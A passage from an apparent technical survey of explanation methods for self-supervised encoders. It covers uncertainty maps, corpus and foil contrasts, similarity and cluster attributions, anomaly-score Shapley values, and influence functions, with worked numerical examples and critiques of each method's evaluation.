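4. Report p̄ᵢ as the importance and p̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ) as the uncertainty.

The division in step 3 helps to rank the important pixels, but p̄ᵢ is then no longer a probability. With RELAX this hardly matters, because all scores in a map are nearly equal and the ratio is close to 1. With another base method, a pixel could score half the maximum and exceed the threshold in all ten runs. It would get p̄ᵢ = 0.5 and the largest possible uncertainty, 0.25, even though the result was the same in every run.

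This uncertainty would also shrink with many more masks per run, because the ten maps would become almost identical and nearly every pixel would fall on the same side of the threshold each time. REPEAT therefore estimates whether sampling noise could push a pixel across the threshold. The threshold is the average of the map, so some pixels always count as important, even if the encoder ignores the image.

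The experiments compared the uncertainty maps of REPEAT, RELAX and several gradient methods. One measure was entropy, which is low when the uncertainty is concentrated on a few pixels. On VOC with a ResNet50, REPEAT had an entropy of 9.97 and RELAX 10.82. A flat map of 224 × 224 pixels has an entropy of ln(50,176) ≈ 10.82, so RELAX's variance is nearly the same at every pixel.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also replaced the encoder's weights with random ones and measured the relative rise in the map's entropy, expecting a sound method to give a more disordered map for a random network. The rise was 0.48 for REPEAT and −0.08 for RELAX. RELAX's result is partly explained by its map already being as flat as possible before the weights were replaced, so its entropy could not rise enough to pass the test.

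Wickstrøm and colleagues also tested whether the total uncertainty is higher for satellite images, which the encoder had not seen in training, than for familiar photographs. They measured this with the AUROC, which is 1 if every satellite image has higher uncertainty than every photograph, 0.5 at chance, and 0 if every satellite image has lower uncertainty. REPEAT scored 1.000 with the ResNet50 and 0.973 with the Vision Transformer, while RELAX scored 0.000 with both. REPEAT also failed on small pictures of clothing enlarged to fit the Vision Transformer, scoring 0.001. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that this was because the pictures have large black backgrounds, so REPEAT rated most pixels as unimportant with low uncertainty.

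REPEAT's importance maps located objects as well as RELAX's, at 0.86 on VOC and 0.71 on COCO with the ResNet50. They were more sensitive to small changes in the input, scoring 0.22 against RELAX's 0.01, where lower is better. None of these tests checks whether a "certainly important" pixel matters to the encoder. The two encoders in the main comparison were also trained with labels, so the results provide little evidence about encoders trained without them.

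REPEAT needs about 10,000 passes through the encoder per image. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network to output the explanation mask, which takes less computation. Møller and colleagues report that the maps are simpler and faster to produce than those from earlier methods, and that localisation remains high.

### Comparing with a corpus and a foil

RELAX and the inner product both compare an altered image with the original. Lin and colleagues argue that this limits the questions a user can ask, since a user may want to know why an image of a dog resembles other dogs, or which parts make it look like a cat. Similarity to the original can also decrease in many directions, some of which correspond to no realistic image.

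Their method, COCOA, lets the user choose a set of examples called the corpus, C, and a second set to contrast it with, the foil, F. It then explains the function

γ(x′) = (1/|C|) Σ_{c∈C} s(f(x′), f(c)) − (1/|F|) Σ_{v∈F} s(f(x′), f(v))

This is the average cosine with the corpus minus the average cosine with the foil. Any of the usual attribution methods can explain it. Rearranging the sums gives a simpler form:

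γ(x′) = ⟨f(x′)/‖f(x′)‖, d⟩

Here d is the average of the corpus representations, each scaled to length 1, minus the same average for the foil. COCOA therefore measures how far the representation points along a fixed direction, from the foil towards the corpus.

In the three-feature example, let the corpus point along the second axis and the foil along the first, so d = (−1, 1). The original representation (3, 0) gives γ = −1. Hiding feature 2 raises γ to 0, so that feature was moving the representation towards the foil. Hiding feature 3 lowers γ to −1.39, so that feature was moving it towards the corpus. Feature 3 scored zero with the inner product, which is also correct because that score measures something different.

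The second form also shows that only the average direction matters, so a corpus made of two very different groups can be a poor choice because its average may resemble neither. Lin and colleagues prove that COCOA weights each group by its size, so a large group can outweigh a small one. If the corpus and foil come from the same kind of images, d is close to zero and mostly noise. A COCOA map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both sets.

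The foil is usually a random sample, so its size matters. For non-negative representations, Lin and colleagues derive the same inequality as RELAX's, which implies that 1,060 foil examples are enough for an error of 0.05 with probability 0.99. They used 1,500, but the corpus can be much smaller, since one example sometimes worked well and corpus sizes of 20 or more all gave similar results.

### Insertion and deletion curves

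To test the maps, Lin and colleagues used two curves first developed for classifiers. Deletion starts with the full image and replaces its pixels with those of a blurred copy, highest-scoring first. Insertion starts with the blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. At each step the tester records some measure of the model's output. A good map should give a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

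For a classifier, the measure is the probability of a class, but for an encoder the tester has to choose a measure. Lin and colleagues first used γ, with the same corpus and foil that had produced the explanation. COCOA did best overall, which they admit is unsurprising because the test measures γ, the quantity COCOA explains. The test can show that the attribution method works on γ, but not that γ was a better quantity to explain.

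Their second measure is the probability that a classifier gives to the corpus's class. They used three encoders: SimCLR on ImageNet photographs, SimSiam (a self-supervised method that needs no contrasting images) on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, and a network trained with labels to find abnormal bones in the MURA X-rays. The first two had a linear classifier trained separately on their representations. The table shows results for Integrated Gradients when the image belongs to the same class as the corpus:

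| | Random | Cosine with original | Inner product with original | COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion | 0.269 | 0.362 | 0.364 | 0.422 |
| CIFAR-10, insertion | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.343 | 0.386 |
| MURA, insertion | 0.624 | 0.631 | 0.696 | 0.807 |
| ImageNet, deletion | 0.268 | 0.136 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| CIFAR-10, deletion | 0.329 | 0.249 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| MURA, deletion | 0.629 | 0.513 | 0.451 | 0.330 |

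In their main results, Lin and colleagues use the label "Label-Free" for a cosine version of Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, which originally uses the inner product. The inner-product scores are in an appendix. The choice of version changes one conclusion, because COCOA's insertion score on CIFAR-10 is lower than the cosine version's but higher than the inner-product version's. On MURA, the cosine version was hardly better than random at insertion, which partly explains COCOA's large lead there.

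Changing the attribution method improved CIFAR-10 insertion far more than replacing the cosine with COCOA did. With RISE instead of Integrated Gradients, insertion rose to 0.630 for the cosine version and 0.663 for COCOA.

The linear classifier makes this test less circular, because COCOA never uses the classifier's weights. The test also has a concrete criterion, which is whether the chosen pixels move the representation across a boundary between classes. But the comparison is uneven, because COCOA received 100 examples from the class whose probability the test measured, while the other methods received only the image. On MURA, the classifier was the network's own final layer, trained together with the encoder, rather than a separate model.

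COCOA's advantage is clearest when the corpus comes from a different class. With RISE on CIFAR-10, COCOA had an insertion score of 0.107, compared with 0.070 for random pixels and 0.039 for the cosine version. The cosine version did worse than random because it restored the pixels that supported the image's own class. Its low score is not evidence that its map was unfaithful, because the map wasn't made to identify pixels that support the other class.

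### Augmented images and text as comparison sets

Lin and colleagues also used COCOA to examine what SimCLR preserves when it alters an image. They used the original photograph as the corpus and explained its altered versions. For an English springer spaniel, the map highlighted the dog's face in every version that the linear classifier recognised. When they rotated the photograph by 90 degrees, a change not included in SimCLR's training, the classifier labelled the dog a llama and the map highlighted its body.

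The corpus can also be text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and it is trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations, so Lin and colleagues could use a sentence such as "This is a photo of a zebra" as the corpus and captions for other things as the foil. In a photograph with a bicycle and a car, changing the caption moved the highlighted region from one to the other. Maps based on similarity to the original image mostly spread over several objects. These results are example pictures without scores, and a well-placed highlight only makes an explanation plausible. Lin and colleagues also warn that COCOA cannot explain similarity to a corpus that the model has learned nothing about. They suggest first checking whether the representation contains information about the corpus, but leave how to do this to future work.

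## Feature importance for similarities, clusters and anomaly scores

Some models trained without labels output a meaningful number. An image search scores how similar two photographs are, a clustering model measures how well an input fits one group rather than another, and an anomaly detector scores how unusual an input is. Explaining these models requires a way to divide that number among the features, but not an invented target such as the inner product with the original representation.

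### Similarity depends on pairs of features

The encoders f_A(x) = (x₁, x₂) and f_B(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 each take two input features. If we measure the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their representations, and both inputs are (1, 1), the similarity is 2 under either encoder. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero and the second input held fixed, gives each feature of the first input a score of 1 under both encoders.

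But the encoders compare the inputs differently. Encoder A multiplies each feature only by the same feature of the other input, whereas encoder B multiplies every feature by every feature:

| | A: with x′₁ | A: with x′₂ | B: with x′₁ | B: with x′₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

If a user sets x₂ and x′₁ to zero, only the product of x₁ and x′₂ remains, and the similarity falls to 0 under A and to ½ under B. The pair scores predict both values, but the single-feature scores can't distinguish the two encoders because they are the row totals, which are the same for both.

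Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended such tables to deep networks with a method called BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output value and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Neuron j receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ aⱼρ(wⱼₖ) / Σⱼ aⱼρ(wⱼₖ), where ρ(w) = w + γ max(0, w)

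Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼₖ is its weight to neuron k in the layer above, and Rₖ is the relevance that k passes down. The constant γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 because its two inputs contribute 3 and −1. The inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1 when γ = 0, and 2.4 and −0.4 when γ = 1, which still sum to 2 but cancel less.

BiLRP runs LRP separately for every coordinate of both representations. It then multiplies the two sets of scores and adds up the products:

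Rᵢᵢ′ = Σₘ LRPᵢ(fₘ, x) · LRPᵢ′(fₘ, x′)

This takes two backward passes per coordinate. The image classifier VGG-16 has thousands of outputs in its last feature layer, so Eberle and colleagues added a random projection that reduces them to 100 dimensions.

The pair scores provably sum to the similarity in networks with ReLU activations and zero biases. To see why biases matter, suppose a neuron outputs 4 by adding a bias of 3 to an input's contribution of 1. If the bias receives its share, the input receives only 1 of the 4 units of relevance. If the input receives all 4, the total is preserved, but the input is credited with 3 units that came from the bias. The standard VGG-16 has biases, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

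### Checking the pair scores

Eberle and colleagues tested explanation methods on a task with known answers: counting the matching digits between two random six-digit sequences. They trained a small network to reproduce this count, with a mean squared error of 0.001, and compared each method's pair scores with the true matches. Simple products of squared inputs did poorly. Hessian × Product, which is BiLRP with γ = 0, did much better but gave some pairs spurious negative scores. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 came closest to the true matches.

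Hessian × Product also conserves the total in such networks, so conservation cannot explain BiLRP's advantage. The advantage came from γ, and a user who doesn't know the right answer has no comparable way to tune it. The test also assumes that two models with the same outputs should have the same explanation, though a network could count matches in a different way.

Vasileiou and Eberle ran a similar test on text in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024). They fine-tuned a language model on a task where similarity depended only on matching nouns. The average cosine similarity between each method's scores and the true noun matches was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for Hessian × Product and 0.67 for a baseline that compares the token embeddings directly.

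Eberle and colleagues also used BiLRP on photographs of faces, and found that similarity at VGG-16's layer 31 depended on little besides the eyes or nose, while layer 17 used more of the face. They suspected that layer 31 had discarded information needed to tell people apart. Linear classifiers trained on the two layers supported this, with an accuracy of 0.19 for layer 31 and 0.62 for layer 17 on a dataset of 605 people. This is useful evidence because the prediction could have failed. However, layer 31 has a much coarser spatial grid, which could reduce its accuracy even if the BiLRP maps were poor. In other work, including *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), researchers have used BiLRP to look for encoders that rely on artefacts.

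### Text and image-text encoders

Möller and colleagues compute token tables for sentence pairs that have the same form as BiLRP's. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* points out that both methods multiply two matrices of sensitivities. BiLRP computes these matrices with propagation rules, while Möller and colleagues use path-averaged gradients, which they call integrated Jacobians. Their scores sum exactly to the predicted similarity, a property called completeness. They take this as proof of faithfulness, but completeness alone doesn't guarantee it.

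Even the sum can take a lot of computation. In their best model, explaining the output in terms of layer 9 with 50 points along the line gave an error of about 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 points for an error of 0.002, and layers closer to the input had not converged after 2,500. A short list of top pairs can also be misleading. The 5% of pairs with the largest absolute scores added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Reducing that deviation below 5 points required at least 78% of the pairs.

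Lucas Möller, now spelled Moeller, later extended the method to CLIP. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, use a black image r_a and a row of padding tokens r_b as references. For an image a and a caption b, their scores sum to

s(a, b) − s(r_a, b) − s(a, r_b) + s(r_a, r_b)

This approximates the similarity s(a, b) only if the other three terms are close to zero. For example, if the four similarities were 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.18, the scores would sum to 0.13. The method needs no fine-tuning, but it may leave much of the similarity unexplained.

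Moeller and colleagues ran a deletion test on the image patches while keeping the caption fixed. For OpenAI's CLIP model, their method gave an area under the similarity curve of 16.3, against 20.5 for a random order (lower is better). It beat all four of the other methods, three of which did worse than random. On captions, it scored about the same as the best of the other methods (1.06 against 1.07), while a random order scored 1.31.

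They also ran a test that needs no masked inputs. They replaced one object in each caption with a plausible wrong one, and checked whether the explanation's score between that word and the original object's place in the image fell. In 100 hand-made pairs, CLIP's similarity and the score each fell in 95.2% of cases. In a larger, automatically generated set, the similarity fell in 89.1% of pairs but the score in only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of those pairs, the wrong word lowered the similarity but not the score at the original object's location.

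One possible reason is that Moeller and colleagues explain the similarity in terms of a late hidden layer, where each patch's vector already contains information from other patches. They warn that their scores are not guaranteed to be faithful. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians with CLIP to predict people's gaze. Agreement with human gaze would be evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model.

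Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, make faithfulness a quantity to optimise. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of image patches and words and records the similarity each time. It then fits the formula

s(M) ≈ e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

where M is the set of visible patches and words, and the sums run over its members and pairs of members. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average squared error. Each patch or word stays visible with probability p, and a p above 0.5 favours inputs that look more like ordinary data. Because CLIP encodes images and captions separately, m masked images and m masked captions provide m² similarities. The number of pairs is still a problem, since 196 patches and 30 words form 25,425 of them.

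This definition makes every explanation's error measurable, an advantage over relying on a correct sum. But the error depends on the chosen masks, so the most faithful explanation at p = 0.7 may not be the most faithful at p = 0.5.

### Rewriting a clustering model as a network

The k-means algorithm represents each cluster by a centroid, the average of its members, and assigns an input to the nearest one. The result is a label with no useful gradient. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, replace it with a function that is positive exactly when the input belongs to cluster c:

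hₖ = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = wₖ·x + bₖ

f_c(x) = min over k ≠ c of hₖ

with wₖ = 2(μ_c − μₖ) and bₖ = ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖². The ‖x‖² terms cancel, so hₖ is an ordinary linear neuron, and taking the minimum selects the closest competing cluster. This small network makes the same assignments as k-means and needs no training.

Kauffmann and colleagues then propagate f_c backwards. First they divide it among the competing clusters in proportion to exp(−βhₖ), where β is one over the average f_c in the dataset, so the closest competitors receive the most. They then divide each competitor's share among the features in proportion to (xᵢ − mᵢₖ)wᵢₖ, where mₖ is the midpoint between the two centroids.

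For example, let μ_c = (4, 2), the only competing centroid be (0, 0), and x = (3, 2). The squared distances are 1 and 13, so f_c = 12. The weights are (8, 4) and the midpoint is (2, 1), so the feature scores are (3 − 2) × 8 = 8 and (2 − 1) × 4 = 4, which sum to 12.

Measuring contributions from the midpoint, where hₖ is zero, removes the bias from the calculation, so the feature scores sum to f_c. The scores also stay the same if all the data and centroids move by the same amount, which leaves the clusters unchanged. The first version of the paper by Kauffmann and colleagues measured contributions from zero, which loses both properties. In the example, this gives the features 24 and 8 and the bias −20, so the feature scores alone do not sum to f_c.

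Conservation is harder to maintain in more complex models. Kernel k-means allows curved boundaries by comparing an input with several points per cluster. In its network version, Kauffmann and colleagues deliberately discard some relevance where a neuron is only weakly active, because such a neuron provides no useful direction in the input. Deep clustering applies k-means to an encoder's representation, so LRP also has to pass through the encoder, where biases make conservation harder to maintain, as they do in BiLRP.

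To check faithfulness, Kauffmann and colleagues used an insertion test that starts with an empty input. For tabular data, a density model fills in the missing features with plausible values. The score is the percentage of steps at which the model assigns the input to its original cluster, so higher is better. These are six of the sixteen models:

| Model | Random | Squared feature value | Integrated Gradients | Kauffmann and colleagues |
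|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, seeds | 75.7 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| k-means, c2000 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Kernel k-means, newsgroup posts | 40.1 | 42.8 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| Kernel k-means, sales | 82.3 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Deep, 10 clusters | 58.7 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 85.8 |
| Deep, 1,000 clusters | 23.0 | 32.5 | 6.8 | 23.4 |

The two deep models in the table use an encoder trained without labels. Their test adds 256 internal feature maps rather than pixels, and replaces missing maps with zeros.

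The new method scored highest on fourteen of the sixteen models. But the squared feature value, which doesn't use the clustering model, nearly tied with it on c2000 and scored highest on sales. The test hardly distinguishes a faithful explanation from an uninformed one on those datasets, so the newsgroup posts and the ten-cluster deep model are much better evidence. With 1,000 clusters, the method barely beat random. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, a larger γ would have put it first, but they found this by looking at the test results.

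The first version of the paper used a different test, which replaced pixels with those of a nearby point on the cluster boundary. Two baselines beat the new method on that test. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that both baselines had an advantage because they used the same boundary point to compute their scores.

### Which feature caused the anomaly

An autoencoder trained on normal data tends to reconstruct unusual inputs badly, so engineers use the total reconstruction error, Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², as an anomaly score. This error is a sum over features, but *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) warns that the feature with the largest term may not be the one that made the input anomalous.

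Suppose all normal inputs are multiples of (1, 1, 3), and a linear autoencoder with a single latent coordinate maps every input to the nearest such multiple. If a fault changes the third feature of (1, 1, 3) from 3 to 14, the autoencoder outputs (4, 4, 12). The squared error is then 9 for each of the two unchanged features, but only 4 for the corrupted one.

The alternative is to attribute the total error, 22, to the inputs. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when someone adds that feature to the input, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The result depends on what stands in for the features not yet added:

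| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (corrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Shapley, baseline (2, 2, 6) | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Shapley, baseline (6, 6, 18) | 15 | 15 | −8 |
| Shapley, missing features fitted to the others | 5.3 | 5.3 | 11.4 |

In this linear example, the Shapley value with a fixed baseline b is (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ). All three versions sum to 22, whatever the network's biases. Yet using the baseline (6, 6, 18), a perfectly normal input, attributes the anomaly to the healthy features, because 14 is closer to 18 than 1 is to 6. The method in the last row avoids this by filling in the missing features with the values that best fit the ones present. The 2019 paper on PCA, a standard linear method that works like this autoencoder, similarly uses a probabilistic model of the data to compute its Shapley values exactly. It supports them with numerical examples and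 describes the work as preliminary.

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) combines the two approaches. It selects the features with the largest errors, then uses SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, to find which inputs produced their reconstructions. In the example, it would select features 1 and 2, both of which are reconstructed as (x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃)/11. This value rises from 2 at the baseline (2, 2, 6) to 4, with feature 3 contributing 2.18 and the other two −0.09 each. The second step thus finds the corrupted feature that the first step missed.

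*Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) applies SHAP directly to the total error of a network attack detector. One attack had an error of 0.73, compared with a base value of 0.025, so its feature scores should sum to about 0.705. The paper then builds a new detector from the 30 highest-scoring features. Better detection would show that these features are useful for finding attacks, but not that the scores correctly explain why the first detector flagged a particular attack.

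Relevance propagation works for anomaly scores too. In *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018), Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon apply it to the one-class SVM, an older detector that describes normal data through a set of training points called support vectors. They rewrite its outlier score as a soft minimum over the distances to these points, since an input is unusual only if it is far from all of them. They report that the explanations are more robust than those from gradients or nearest-neighbour comparisons. Robustness is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly robust without being faithful.

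## Example importance from training gradients and from distances

Example importance methods fall into two families. Loss-based methods estimate how removing a training image and retraining the model would change the loss on an input, such as a handwritten 9. Distance-based methods find training images whose representations are close to that of the 9. Both kinds already existed for models trained with labels, and Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted them to encoders trained without labels.

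### Estimating the effect of a removal

Let θ* be the model's weights after training on N examples, and θ₋ₙ the weights after training without the example xⁿ. A loss-based score estimates the difference

L(x, θ₋ₙ) − L(x, θ*)

where L(x, θ) is the loss on the input x. If the difference is positive, removing xⁿ makes the loss on x worse, and researchers call xⁿ a proponent of x. If it is negative, xⁿ is an opponent.

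Calculating this directly takes a new training run for every example. The influence function, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimates it from the trained model alone. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Giving xⁿ slightly less weight upsets this balance, and the model's weights shift until the gradients cancel again. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Extrapolating from slightly less weight to no weight at all gives

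θ₋ₙ − θ* ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(xⁿ)

and multiplying by the gradient of the loss on x gives the score:

L(x, θ₋ₙ) − L(x, θ*) ≈ (1/N) ⟨∇L(x), H⁻¹ ∇L(xⁿ)⟩

For example, suppose a model is a single number θ, and training brings it as close as possible to 1, 2 and 6 in squared error, which gives their average, θ* = 3. Without the 6, θ* would be 1.5, so the loss on a new value of 5 would rise from 4 to 12.25, an increase of 8.25. The formula uses the gradients at θ = 3, which are −4 for the 5 and −6 for the 6, and H = 2. It gives (1/3) × (−4) × (−6) / 2 = 4. This estimate has the right sign but is less than half the true increase, because removing one of three examples is a large change. In this model, the estimated shift in θ is (N − 1)/N times the true shift, so the error in the shift is negligible with thousands of examples.

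The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and that retraining would end up near the same minimum. The Hessian is also very large. The digit autoencoder has about 87,000 weights, so its Hessian has over 7 billion entries.

Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid building this matrix by using a standard recursion. They start with v₀ = ∇L(x) and repeat the update

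v ← v₀ + (I − H)v

with a fresh estimate of H from a random sample of training examples each time. If v stops changing, then Hv = v₀, so v is the required H⁻¹∇L(x). They stopped after 100 updates because of limited computing power. In a direction where the curvature is 0.001, the correct result is 1,000 times the starting value, but 100 updates only reach about 96 times. The score therefore gives too little weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat. In a direction with curvature above 2, the updates grow without limit.

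TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not need the Hessian. A gradient step on xⁿ with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇L(xⁿ), which lowers the loss on x by about η⟨∇L(x), ∇L(xⁿ)⟩. TracIn adds up these reductions over T saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

cⁿ = Σₜ ηₜ ⟨∇L(x, θₜ), ∇L(xⁿ, θₜ)⟩

Crabbé and van der Schaar saved a checkpoint every 10 epochs (passes through the training data). TracIn estimates how much the steps taken on xⁿ reduced the loss on x. This is close to the effect of removing xⁿ, but not identical, because removing xⁿ would also have changed the later steps on other examples.

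### Leaving out the decoder

Neither formula mentions labels, so an autoencoder's reconstruction error can serve as L. But the reconstruction error depends on the decoder's weights too, and the engineer usually discards the decoder after training. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore differentiate the loss only with respect to the encoder's weights. Writing this gradient as ∇ₑ and the matching block of the Hessian as Hₑ, the two scores become

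cⁿ = (1/N) ⟨∇ₑL(x), Hₑ⁻¹ ∇ₑL(xⁿ)⟩ and cⁿ = Σₜ ηₜ ⟨∇ₑL(x, θₜ), ∇ₑL(xⁿ, θₜ)⟩

Leaving out the decoder gradients can reverse a score's sign. Suppose that at one checkpoint the encoder gradients for x and xⁿ are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the decoder gradients are 3 and −2. The encoder contributes 4 and the decoder −6. With a learning rate of 1, the full TracIn score is −2, which makes the training example an opponent, but the encoder-only score is 4, which makes it a proponent.

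The decoder still affects the result because the encoder's gradient passes through it. For the influence function, the encoder-only formula corresponds to removing xⁿ and retraining only the encoder, with the decoder frozen at its final weights. Full retraining would also change the decoder, and the encoder would adapt to the new decoder.

There is a bigger limitation, which is that the score still measures reconstruction error and not the representation. If the autoencoder reconstructs x perfectly, the squared error is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Every training example then gets an influence score of zero, though the representation of x obviously came from somewhere. The estimated weight shift offers a way around this. If J is the matrix of derivatives of f(x) with respect to the encoder's weights, then

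(1/N) J Hₑ⁻¹ ∇ₑL(xⁿ)

is the predicted movement of the representation itself, and its length could serve as a score. It would have no sign, so it could not separate proponents from opponents, and it would still assume a frozen decoder.

### Losses with random draws

A VAE adds a difficulty because its loss is an average over random draws of the latent vector. Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, adapted TracIn to this case. They asked which training examples most increased the likelihood of an input, or most reduced the loss on it, because without labels they could not ask which examples led to a prediction.

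Their method, VAE-TracIn, works as follows at each checkpoint:

1. Draw m latent vectors from the encoder's distribution for the training example, and another m for the input being explained.
2. For each set of draws, average the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoder's weights, and do the same for the encoder's weights.
3. Take the inner product of the two decoder averages and add the inner product of the two encoder averages.

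The score is the sum of these results over all checkpoints. Using separate draws for the two inputs matters when an example is compared with itself, because the square of any random error shared by both averages would inflate the score.

Kong and Chaudhuri prove that an average over m draws estimates the exact influence of one example on another with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if m is on the order of 1/(ε²δ). Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and cutting the failure probability from 10% to 1% takes ten times as many. This bound covers only the randomness of the draws, not the error from replacing a real removal with gradients at a few checkpoints.

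The type of gradient estimate also affects the noise. Kong and Chaudhuri's printed formula multiplies the loss at each draw by the gradient of the encoder's log-probability for that draw. This estimate is correct on average but tends to be noisy. Differentiating through z = μ(x) + σ(x) ⊙ ε, as in VAE training, gives the same average and usually needs fewer draws.

VAE-TracIn adds the encoder's and decoder's contributions, which makes sense for explaining likelihood because it depends on both. Someone who only wants to explain the encoder can use the encoder's term alone. Kong and Chaudhuri also tried Koh and Liang's Hessian-based method but found it inaccurate for VAEs, possibly because its numerical approximation was unstable.

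### When the loss depends on other examples

All of these formulas need a loss that splits into one term per example, and contrastive losses do not split this way. In SimCLR, each image also appears in the loss terms of the other images in its batch, so removing it deletes its own term and changes all the others. Crabbé and van der Schaar saw no obvious way to extend loss-based scores to this setting and applied only distance-based methods to SimCLR.

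Suppose, for example, that the exponentiated similarities in one loss term are 6 for the matching variant, and 3 and 1 for two other images. The loss is −log(6/10) = 0.51. Removing the image that contributes 3 lowers the loss to −log(6/7) = 0.15, a drop of 0.36 without any change to the encoder.

Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, handle this by computing the total training loss twice at the same weights, with and without the example, and differentiating the difference:

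θ₋ₙ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹ ∇(L_all − L_without n)

Here H is the Hessian of the total loss instead of the average. If the loss does split into separate terms, everything cancels except the term for xⁿ, and the formula reduces to the ordinary influence function. The derivation assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. It also assumes a fixed loss, but SimCLR's loss changes because SimCLR puts images into new random batches every epoch. Deng and colleagues' only contrastive experiment used a two-layer model of a small social network, so it is hard to know how well the method would work for a large image encoder.

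*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) applies influence functions to models like CLIP, separating the two roles that each image-caption pair plays in its batch. The ordinary influence function formula applies to the pair's own loss terms, where it is the positive example. The pair also appears as a negative example in the denominators of the other pairs' loss terms. The method multiplies its contribution there by a number ζ, where ζ = 1 gives the original loss and ζ = 0 removes the pair, and then makes a linear approximation around ζ = 1.

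For each of the other pairs, this approximation subtracts the removed pair's share of the denominator. In the example above, that share is 3/10, so the loss is estimated to fall by 0.30, while it actually falls by 0.36. The formula in the preprint has this fraction upside down, which would give 10/3 and assign the most weight to the least similar pairs. Anyone who implements the method from the text should invert the fraction.

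Other self-supervised losses are easier to handle. Barlow Twins trains an encoder to make the coordinates of two variants agree while keeping different coordinates uncorrelated. Its loss depends on the data only through averages over the training set. Zarvandi and colleagues point out that the effect of an example on these averages can be differentiated, so the chain rule gives the example's influence.

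Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, avoid the batch altogether. Their method, Influence-SSL, replaces the example's training loss with the cosine distance between the representations of an image and an altered copy of it:

ℓᵢ = 1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(x̂ᵢ))

Iᵢ = −∇ℓᵢᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The distance depends on only one image, so the formula works for any self-supervised encoder. But the gradient ∇ℓᵢ appears twice, so Iᵢ measures an image's influence on itself. It can be used to rank the training images by how strongly each affects its own stability, but not to find the images that matter most to a particular image of a 9. Harilal and colleagues leave influence between different images to future work. The replacement also leaves out half of what SimCLR learns, since giving every image the same representation would reduce the cosine distance to zero just as easily.

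For a linear encoder with weight matrix W, Harilal and colleagues prove that, with a squared distance and a small alteration εδ(x), the score becomes −2ε²‖Wδ(x)‖². This measures how far the alteration moves the representation. The other training images affect the score only through W, and the formula can also score images outside the training set. The score therefore measures an image's sensitivity to alteration in this case, the only one with an exact result. Connecting that sensitivity to the image's effect on training requires a further argument.

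Their experiments fit this reading. In CIFAR-10, the five cars with the lowest influence on an encoder trained with BYOL, a self-supervised method without negative examples, were all copies of the same photograph. Harilal and colleagues explain that each copy contributes little because it is redundant. Another possible reason is that the encoder trained on this photograph more often than on others and became unusually stable on it. The choice of alteration also matters, because they computed the scores with Gaussian noise, while the encoders learned from crops, colour changes and blurring.

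### Scores from distances

Distance-based methods need only the encoder's output, so they apply to contrastive encoders without any changes. The simplest is deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN), which Papernot and McDaniel proposed for classifiers in 2018. It finds the K training examples whose representations are closest to f(x) and gives each a weight:

cⁿ = κ(f(xⁿ), f(x)) if xⁿ is among the K nearest, and 0 otherwise

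The function κ measures similarity. Crabbé and van der Schaar set it to the reciprocal of the distance, and removed the restriction to K neighbours so that every training example received a score.

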